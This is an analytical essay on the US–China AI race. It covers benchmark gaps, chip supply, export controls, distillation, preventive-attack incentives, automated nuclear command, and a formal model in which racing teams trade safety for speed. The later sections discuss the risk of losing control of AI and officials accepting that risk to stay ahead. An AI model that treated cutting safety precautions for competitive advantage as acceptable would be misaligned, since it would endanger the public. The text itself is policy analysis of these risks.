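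The two methods disagree because scores jump when companies release new models. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind counting from the January model, and two months behind counting from the July one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines fitted to each country's models, which would give a gap of about five months in this example.

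Percentages are even less reliable and mean little without the test that produced them. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%. But by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 28% lower than the best American model's 65. In CAISI's tests, the same two models were 6% apart on the science questions and 44% apart on the programming test.

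The ranking also changes quickly. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world that month, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

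Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether it could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. It never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

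An American lead of about six to eight months in general ability fits the better evidence from 2026. Tom's Hardware suggests the lead may grow to nine months, but that is partly a forecast. All these estimates are based on models that outsiders can test, so the true lead is larger if American labs keep their best systems for their own research.

### What a lag in months amounts to

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when AI improves quickly. One common measure of ability is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. Suppose this length doubles every four months, and the best American model can do a 16-hour task. A model four months behind could then do an 8-hour task.

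| China's lag | American advantage in task length | What the Chinese model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 8 hours |
| 7 months | About 3.4 times | About 4.8 hours |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2 hours |

These factors do not measure relative military power. Researchers mostly measure task length on software tasks, where a computer can check the answer, while commanders face enemies who hide and change their plans. Power also depends on how many missiles and pilots a country has, how many copies of a model it can run, what weapons it can build and whether its officers know how to use them. Some advantages also appear all at once. If finding a particular flaw takes ten hours of skilled work, the 16-hour model can find it and the 8-hour one probably cannot, but a model able to do 100-hour tasks would provide no further advantage from that flaw.

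### Chips, electricity and money

The American lead is much larger in chips than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei's output of computing power falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. That could happen even if Huawei's output grows, for example if it rises by 50% while Nvidia's triples. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia alone understates the American lead because Google and Amazon also make AI chips, but it also leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors.

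The quality of each chip matters too. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Huawei would need between 18 and 25 of its forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips to match the arithmetic speed of one of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, but only about five to match the speed at which Rubin reads its memory. Huawei's disadvantage is therefore smaller on work that depends mostly on memory speed, which often includes answering users' questions.

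Chinese factories cannot easily close this gap because they lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Anthropic adds that these factories cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Alvin Graylin, the technology executive who wrote the Asia Society essay, is more optimistic about Chinese industry, but he also puts its chips one or two generations behind.

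China's advantage is electricity. Graylin writes that China builds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Cheap power lets a company run inefficient chips at a bearable cost, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. If chips became plentiful, electricity could become the limit instead, and then China would be better placed.

The American lead is larger in investment than in research. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, according to Business Today. Stanford's researchers caution that this understates China's spending, since much of it comes through the state. In research, China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, while the American count fell from 64 to 46.

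### Use in the economy and the armed forces

China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, according to Graylin, and four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. OpenRouter lets developers switch between many companies' models, so it attracts people who care about price. Anthropic argues that larger businesses still use Chinese open models less than closed American ones. None of these claims measures how much AI has raised output in either country.

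Military use is even harder to compare. Graylin reports that American certification for classified systems can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that planners of operations in Iran used a 20-month-old model. Anthropic says the Chinese army already buys DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and expects such abilities to reach the field in weeks.

If both are right, slow procurement could cancel the American lead. Suppose an American lab is eight months ahead, but its army needs 12 months to approve a model, while the Chinese army needs two. Chinese forces would get an equally good model ten months after the American lab built its own, and two months before American forces could use theirs. But no public data show how quickly the Chinese army adopts new models, or how well those models work.

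### What export controls have kept out

Companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China. This requirement is meant to limit the chips Chinese labs have for training models, testing new methods and serving customers. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, so that it cannot easily replace the missing chips with its own. Chinese companies can still try to smuggle chips, rent them abroad, buy weaker ones with permission or make their own.

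Nobody has a reliable public count of smuggled chips. The Supermicro case involves servers worth $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Critics faulted American officials for failing to act on the company, which denies diverting any chips to China. Both sums are large enough to matter to a leading lab. But only the Supermicro case has led to criminal charges, and neither sum shows how many chips Chinese labs ended up using.

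Renting chips abroad was a bigger gap in the rules, because the controls covered shipments and not remote use. The rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers middlemen who train models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

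That limit still allows useful work. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them could repeat the training of Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3 model in about six months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used. Repeating the training of xAI's Grok 4, from the same month, would take more than 50 years. A Chinese company could also rent smaller amounts of computing power at several sites, as long as the sites didn't share work. That would do little for training a very large model, but it could help the company serve customers.

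The legal sale of H200 chips has so far added little to China's supply. Graylin reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks in the spring suggested China had bought none. By then Beijing required Chinese companies to get its approval before buying them. Bessent said in November that orders were still few. China's chip shortage is therefore partly Beijing's choice and not only the result of American controls.

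The first reports after the November rule suggest it had some effect. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in Asian data centres. One would expect spare capacity if Chinese customers had lost access. But data centres already serving those customers had 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so some operators may have cut them off early to be safe. It is too soon to know whether those customers will find other suppliers.

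By late November, American companies had released better models, and Artificial Analysis had changed its index in ways that slightly lowered Chinese scores. The rule cannot explain why American models were so far ahead then, because labs had trained the models being compared months earlier.

### Whether controls widen the gap or speed up self-reliance

Anthropic bases its argument that export controls widen the gap partly on statements from Chinese companies. Executives at leading Chinese labs say a shortage of computing power is a main constraint, and they blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge", and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own. These executives know the industry, but a company that wants to buy American chips also has a reason to stress how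 much it needs them.

Graylin begins his case against controls with the narrowing gap. He writes that China once trailed by 12 to 14 months and that by spring 2026 it trailed by two or three, while Washington kept tightening its rules. His latest figure is much lower than CAISI's. The trend counts against the claim that withholding chips is enough to make the lead grow, but it doesn't show that controls failed, because China might have caught up completely without them.

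Epoch AI's data support him on one point. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 100 times as much computing power as Alibaba used for Qwen3, yet Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on Epoch's index, which equals roughly two months of progress. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, and Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative. Alibaba may also have learned from American models. Still, a lab with far fewer chips can stay close if it uses them well and doesn't have to discover everything itself.

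Anthropic replies that better methods multiply the value of computing power rather than replacing it. If both countries learn to train models ten times as efficiently, the country with 11 times as many chips still has an 11-fold advantage. Anthropic also argues that more chips help a lab discover better methods. That argument is strong if each country has to find its own methods, but weaker if Chinese labs can easily copy American ones.

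Graylin also argues that denying chips pushes China to build a complete industry of its own. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's, and every lab that switches gives Huawei more users, more testing and more money. Once Chinese labs no longer need American chips, Washington can no longer use them as leverage. Nvidia made a similar argument against the limits on remote access, though those limits would also reduce its sales.

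Both effects can be real because they work at different speeds. Suppose China would trail by four months without export controls, but with them trails by ten months until 2032, when its own chips become good enough to bring the gap back to four. If AGI arrives in 2028, the controls will have added six months to the American lead. If it arrives in 2035, they will have added nothing, and American companies will have lost their Chinese market. People who expect AGI soon therefore have better reason to support controls than people who expect it late.

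### How a lead leaks

Customs officers can stop shipments of chips, but much of what makes a model good is knowledge, which can leave a lab in several ways.

Published research is the oldest way for knowledge to spread between labs. A paper that describes a better training method saves every other lab the failed experiments that led to it. American labs benefit too, because Chinese labs usually publish detailed papers with their main releases.

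Open models reveal even more, because other labs can study and build on them. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, so knowledge now often passes from China to the United States this way. Graylin points out that the American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models to themselves, which would reduce this transfer.

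Distillation, or training on another model's answers, works even when a lab cannot download that model. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively, The Korea Times reported. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says in Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026) that American labs use enormous amounts of computing power to advance the frontier, and that Chinese developers can learn from the result. Several Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation. Graylin says that almost all labs distil models, including each other's.

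Distillation probably helps a follower stay close more than it helps one overtake, because someone else has to build the better model first. It also copies some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. That would make sense if American companies block dangerous answers, since rivals could not then train on them. American labs have also begun to hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, those defences may be as much of a reason as chip controls.

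Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. An engineer who has seen which ideas failed can save a new employer months of work without taking any documents. According to Graylin, about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China. Stopping knowledge from reaching China this way would mean keeping Chinese researchers out of American labs, which would then lose some of their best people.

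Theft could erase a lead fastest, because a stolen model is already trained. Graylin mentions that Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code for one of its products, and also mentions reports that unauthorised people gained access to the company's Mythos. Both episodes suggest that secrets are hard to keep, though neither shows that China obtained a leading model. A thief would still need chips to run the model for many users or to train its successor.

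A simple model shows how leaks and chip controls combine. Suppose a new idea takes three months to reach a Chinese lab, which then needs four months to train a model that uses it. The lag is seven months. If controls halve the lab's computing power and training takes twice as long, the lag grows to 11 months. If training still takes four months but the idea takes six months to leak, the lag grows to 10 months. Better security at American labs could therefore add nearly as much to the lag as halving Chinese labs' computing power, and it would give Beijing less reason to retaliate.

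### Whether delay amounts to prevention

Export controls have probably delayed China, but nobody can say by how much, because nobody can observe what Chinese labs would have done with unlimited chips. The controls account for the whole lag of six to eight months if Chinese labs would otherwise have drawn level with American ones, but for only two to four months if they would have trailed by four anyway. Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months remains a forecast, because it depends on closing gaps in the controls that were still open until November 2026.

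In Epoch AI's comparison, Chinese models took at most 14 months to reach American levels, so China has been delayed but not stopped. Controls would prevent China from building AGI only if the lag kept growing or if the United States used its extra months to shut China out for good. The second possibility requires a lead of that length to be decisive.

A delay can still be valuable even if China always catches up. The UK AI Security Institute treats the lag as time for defenders to repair their systems with the best closed models before anyone can download a model with similar skills. On the institute's shorter tests, GLM-5.2 matched the hacking skills of an American model released four months earlier, so a hospital or power company had about four months to act, and doubling that time would help.

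Controls may also limit how much AI China can use after they stop limiting how good it is. Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter rules America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If both countries had equally good models and used their chips equally well, America could run about 11 copies for every Chinese one. That would matter a great deal for designing thousands of products or weapons at once, but much less for a single cyberattack or for watching dissidents with models small enough to run on cheap chips.

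## Whether a race makes war more likely

A government that expects to fall behind its rival for good has a reason to fight while it still can, whereas one that expects to trail by a few months can wait and catch up. The stronger side might promise to treat the weaker one well, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had won the race. Two governments could therefore go to war even though both would have preferred peace.

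Strategists call this a preventive attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, uses the term for any use of force or similar means to weaken an adversary before an expected conflict. The attacker could hit laboratories, chip factories, data centres or power lines, tamper with the AI models, or threaten or kill researchers. Its methods could range from missile strikes to hacking that nobody notices for months.

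### When an attack would pay

Attacking a rival's AI project is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C* + *r* × *W*

- *p* is the chance that the project, left alone, would make the rival dominant.
- *s* is the chance that an attack would stop it.
- *L* is the loss from being dominated.
- *C* is the direct cost of the attack.
- *r* is the chance that the attack leads to a major war.
- *W* is the cost of that war.

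The left side is the loss an attacker can expect to avoid, and the right side is the loss it can expect to suffer. The table uses illustrative numbers, with domination and major war each counted as a loss of 100 and the direct loss from attacking set at 2.

| Chance that the attack works | Chance of major war | Attack pays if the chance of dominance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 40% |
| 60% | 10% | 20% |
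| 30% | 20% | 73% |
| 60% | 20% | 37% |
| 30% | 30% | Never |

Nobody knows the real values, and the result depends heavily on how bad leaders think domination would be compared with war. If a nuclear war would be five times as bad as domination, an attack is never worthwhile in the first row, and in the second it is worthwhile only if the chance of dominance is above 87%. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

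A race makes several of these numbers worse. Money and haste raise the chance that one side's project succeeds, and speeches about winning everything raise the loss the other side expects. If companies concentrate computing power in a few enormous data centres to save time, an attack is also more likely to work. Advocates of an American lead can reply that a stronger America would make any war costlier for China. That would help only if the added strength existed before Beijing decided whether to attack.

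The condition compares attacking only with doing nothing. Beijing could also steal the American model, speed up its own work or negotiate. Suppose it sees a 50% chance of American dominance but expects its spies to prevent 70% of those cases. The remaining chance is 15%, too low for an attack to be worthwhile in any row of the table. Mueller thinks China might let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work and hope to use it better, in which case an attack would destroy the research it wanted to copy.

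### RAND's study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) provide the most detailed work on this danger in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assume that technical progress stays rapid and study its political effects. They identify what makes preventive war more or less likely, apply these factors to AGI, and work through three scenarios.

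Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four main variables: the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, how much a country would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to the terms in the condition above. The condition omits the fourth, which makes a large difference. If leaders see a 5% chance of major war without an attack and a 10% chance with one, the attack adds only five percentage points, and the threshold in the first row falls from 40% to 23%.

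Burdette and Demelash find the danger of war greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead rests on much the same expectations. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has more time and less reason to attack.

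They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

The finding about monopolies makes sense under the condition above, because a country that already had AGI might expect its attack to work better and retaliation to do less harm. If its attack had a 60% chance of working and only a 5% chance of starting a major war, attacking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of losing out to a rival was above 12%. This is awkward for advocates of an American lead, because the country most likely to attack would be the one that won the race, and they want that to be the United States. It also gives Beijing more reason to doubt the promise Aschenbrenner proposes,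 that the United States would not interfere in China's affairs.

"Low" is a judgement rather than a measured frequency, since no country has ever had AGI. Comparing the two kinds of attack is more useful because the result depends less on how likely war is overall.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, infers from the paper that officials who understand how powerful AI could become may be more willing to attack than officials who ignore the subject. This is a problem for people who try to persuade governments that AGI is near, because they may make an attack more likely. Clark doesn't conclude that anyone should keep officials ignorant.

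Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, recommend dispersing, protecting and duplicating data centres so that an attack would achieve less. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) do not recommend this in their proposal for MAIM.

### What nuclear rivals did

Governments have faced this choice before, over nuclear weapons. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and it considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were among those who saw a case for acting while the monopoly lasted. The United States did not attack. It had few bombs at first, and in a war it could have lost western Europe, where the Soviet army was much stronger. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

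In 1969 the Soviet Union was stronger than China. After their troops fought on the border that March, Moscow considered attacking China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb in 1964 but still had few ways to deliver one. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. Moscow held back, and it opened border talks with Beijing that autumn. The threat may have helped persuade Beijing to negotiate.

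Both cases support Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive war is unlikely. America's restraint in the 1940s is also weak evidence against the idea that a monopolist is more likely to attack. China and the United States can now destroy each other's cities, so either would risk more by attacking than Moscow would have in 1969. But some leaders may believe that superintelligence could make their nuclear arsenals useless, which a Chinese bomb could not have done to the Soviet arsenal. Those leaders would have more to lose by waiting than Moscow did.

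Countries have been more willing to attack when the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers three decades in which the United States, Israel, Iran and Iraq planned or carried out strikes on nuclear programmes in Israel, Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea. In the best-known strike, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The bombing destroyed the building, but Iraq went on seeking the bomb in greater secrecy, so even a successful strike may not stop a project for long.

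Mueller mentions a more worrying, non-nuclear precedent in Japan's 1941 attack on a much stronger United States. Japan's leaders attacked because they saw no acceptable future in peace, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing certain defeat in a race to AGI might feel similarly.

### What wargames can show

Researchers also use wargames to study how leaders might behave. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on facilitators' observations of 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which players act for governments and AI companies. It reports that races were destabilising and that the international agreements players made were hard to keep.

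Games like this can show how a crisis might develop and which options players overlook. They can't measure the probability of war, because the designers decide how powerful AI is and how well attacks work. The players also know that nobody will die and that the game will end soon, so they may take risks that a president would not. Even if none of 43 games had ended in war, a war rate of about 7% per game would still be plausible, and the rate in real crises could be different.

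*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants considered how the American government should respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect their willingness to attack. It also suggests that frightened officials might skip the checks most likely to catch a false alarm. However, participants who already favoured aggressive policies may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage.

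### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues almost the opposite in her chapter of the collection: a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. States that can't tell whether a rival's new technology is for attack or defence tend to assume the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

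Kreps expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, so the uncertainty could last for decades. She thinks faster and more open progress would shorten that period. She also expects AGI to help leaders avoid war, for example by forecasting how a blockade might escalate or how a rival would interpret a threat. Governments and companies would run their own forecasting systems but agree on how to test them and present the results. Leaders might then see the same dangers even if they didn't trust each other.

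Whether speed lowers the total risk of war depends on how it changes the risk in each year. With a 2% yearly chance of war, the total risk over 20 years of uncertainty is about 33%. If a race shortens the period to five years but raises the yearly chance to 5%, the total falls to 23%. If the yearly chance rises to 10%, the total is 41%, and the race has made war more likely. Kreps gives reasons to want a shorter period, but she doesn't show that the yearly risk would stay low enough.

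Kreps's argument also requires governments to be able to see their rivals' test results and the scale of their training. Checks on chips and electricity use would help. She accepts that a country that shared this information alone might put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy.

Many Chinese models are currently open, and the 2025 Action Plan supports open models too. But companies publish partly to attract customers and build their reputations, and American labs already withhold much of their most valuable work.

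Racing states would therefore probably hide what their rivals most needed to know. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous because rapid, complex change makes international crises likely. The collection's editors think the disagreement with Kreps probably depends on whether competition also discourages openness.

Openness helps most when a rival's fears are exaggerated, but even complete openness would not always prevent war. Suppose Beijing will attack if it thinks the chance of American dominance is above 40%. If it knows nothing about the American project and guesses 50%, it attacks. If it could see everything, it would attack only in the half of cases where the project was about to succeed, so openness would halve the risk. But if it guesses 30%, it doesn't attack while it is uncertain, and openness would lead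 it to attack in the 30% of cases where the project was about to succeed.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty could add to the pressure for preventive action, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is unclear. Mueller doubts that AGI would remove this uncertainty. He expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because they have many causes and there are few past examples.

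### What leaders believe, and three ways to avert an attack

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can actually do. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, a government might attack if it doubts that deterrence will hold. Mistaken beliefs can also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and Chinese advisers' doubts could have the same calming effect.

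A declared race works against that calm. An administration can't easily persuade Congress to spend heavily on AGI by arguing that the winner will dominate, while assuring Beijing that it has little to fear. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. He admits that the American government has less influence over beliefs about AGI than the companies do, and they attract investors by making large claims.

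He groups the ways to avert an attack into three approaches, each of which changes a different part of the attacker's calculation.

| Approach | What a government does | What the attacker expects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Hides, hardens and duplicates AI facilities, or strikes the rival's means of attack first | A smaller chance of success | Protection is expensive and leaves gaps, and striking first could start the war |
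| Threaten and respond | Promises to retaliate | Higher costs and a greater risk of war | Threats are hard to believe after a small attack, and useless if nobody knows who did it |
| Reassure and reward | Offers openness, shared technology or other benefits | A smaller loss from coming second | Suspicion changes slowly, and governments can break promises |

Small, hidden attacks are the hardest to prevent. Suppose a cyberattack has only a 5% chance of stopping the rival's project, a 1% chance of causing a major war, and a direct loss to the attacker of 0.1. If domination and war are each a loss of 100, the attack is worthwhile whenever the rival's chance of dominance is above 22%. Better protection might cut the attack's chance of success to 1%, which would make it never worthwhile. But defenses against missiles don't stop hackers, and an attacker can choose the weakest point.

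*Demonstrating Restraint* argues that giving rivals a little more confidence that the leader won't trample them might be enough to keep them from going to war. If Beijing came to see American dominance as a loss of 60 instead of 100, the threshold in the first row of the table above would rise from 40% to 67%. Mueller warns that racing hard makes reassurance more difficult, but that holding back may not change Beijing's mind much either. Foreign governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions, and they trust actions more than words.

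The approaches can also conflict. Sharing technology to reassure a rival, for example, may make the rival better at attacking. Mueller therefore prefers measures that help without threatening anyone, such as backup facilities, better ways to trace attacks, and talks with China. Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. They would take such precautions however AGI develops, and would also prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

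### Taiwan's chip factories

A preventive attack could fall on Taiwan rather than on American soil. The self-governing island, which Beijing claims, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

Export controls may add to this danger. When Chinese companies could freely buy the best chips made in Taiwan, a war that wrecked the factories would have hurt AI in both countries. As controls reduce what China can buy from those factories, it would lose less from such a war, while American labs would still lose a supplier they can't quickly replace. A Chinese government that thought it was losing the race might find that imbalance attractive.

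However, an attack would not affect the chips already running in American data centres, so stopping the supply of new ones might come too late if AGI were a year away. The shortage would matter much more if AGI were ten years away, but Beijing would then have less reason to panic.

Seizing or blockading Taiwan would also be far more likely than a cyberattack to cause war with the United States. Suppose it had a 60% chance of stopping the American project and a 50% chance of causing a major war. With the other numbers unchanged, Beijing would gain from it only if the chance of American dominance was above 87%. But if Beijing already saw a 40% chance of war over Taiwan, the attack would add only ten percentage points, and the threshold would fall to 20%. A race is therefore most dangerous when the two countries already expect to fight over Taiwan for other reasons.

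An American lead in military AI could instead make war less likely. If it could help Taiwan defeat an invasion, Beijing would have less reason to attempt one. Washington could pursue such a lead, for example in drones and targeting, without racing to AGI.

Mueller points out that a war over Taiwan could also spread to each side's AI industry, whatever started it. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a conflict with the United States that did not start over AI.

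### Pressure to automate nuclear decisions

Fear of a surprise attack also affects how a country controls its nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders thought American AI could find their missiles or cut their communications, they would want to be able to launch sooner. With only minutes to decide, they might let software determine whether an attack had begun, or even order the response.

Rendall and colleagues expect automating nuclear decisions to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Automation can also make a threat more believable, because nobody could lose their nerve at the last moment. But AI may miss things that people grasp intuitively, and adversaries can trick it. The political scientist Kenneth Payne, whose work they cite, thinks an AI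 that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that officials on both sides avoided.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But that evidence comes from wars that people decided to fight, so it would be a poor guide to a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision.

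For now, American officials say that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, and Futurism quotes a senior official who supports this. But Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says in the same article that, as far as his organisation can tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command. Some experts fear that the commitment to human control will weaken as Russia and China bring AI into their own command systems.

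Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons still allows software to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response. A president with five minutes to act would still make the decision, but would have little time to question the software's recommendation.

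## Whether a lead buys time for safety or a race uses it up

Advocates of an American lead argue that it would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check its systems and still finish first. This is why Aschenbrenner wants a "healthy lead". Critics reply that a country that has raced to get ahead won't dare to stop, because its leaders will still fear the close rival that made them speed up.

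Both could be right, since a leader may have time for safety and choose not to use it.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model of the trade-off between safety and speed. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

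The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place. If it chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *g*. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *g*, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back as long as

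*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *g*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *g*/*e*. The leader chooses *g*/*e*, or 1 if that number is larger than 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Doubling the gap instead would have the same effect.

In this model, a larger lead therefore increases safety, but enmity reduces the gain. Chip controls that doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would leave safety unchanged if they also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1. At full enmity, the leader can choose complete safety only if it would still beat a follower that took no precautions.

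Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about abilities usually makes teams take more risks. The table gives the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from their formulas. Abilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, and a high maximum means that winning depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum ability | Teams know no abilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all abilities |
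|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about abilities gains only a small, uncertain advantage from cutting precautions, but one that knows a rival is just behind can see that it will lose unless it cuts them. The last row is a partial exception, because enmity is low and skill counts for little, so teams that know their own ability are safer if they also know their rival's.

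Public rankings of American and Chinese models provide this kind of information. A headline that China has nearly caught up could push an American lab to cut its testing, even if the ranking is wrong. Kreps hopes that openness would calm rivals, which could make war less likely, but openness could also make accidents more likely. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build.

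The model makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that all teams agree on how likely a disaster is and that every precaution slows a team down, although some precautions make a product more reliable and easier to sell. It also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

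### What a lead in months would buy

Suppose complete safety would delay an AI by 12 months compared with taking no precautions. A lead of seven months, about what the United States has over China, is a gap of about 0.58 (7/12). At full enmity the chance of disaster is 42%, and at half enmity the leader can take every precaution. If complete safety took 24 months, the same lead would leave a 71% chance of disaster at full enmity and 42% at half.

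But these figures treat the United States as one team, when it has several competing companies. A lab that is seven months ahead of China may be only one month ahead of another American lab. If complete safety takes 12 months, that one-month lead is a gap of 0.08. Even if American companies felt only a quarter of full enmity towards each other, the chance of disaster would be 67%.

America's lead over China does much less for safety if American companies can't agree to use the extra time for safety work. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity between them through shared technology or joint projects. A government could also set one safety standard for all its companies, so that none would lose customers to a less careful domestic rival.

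### The evidence that competition cuts corners

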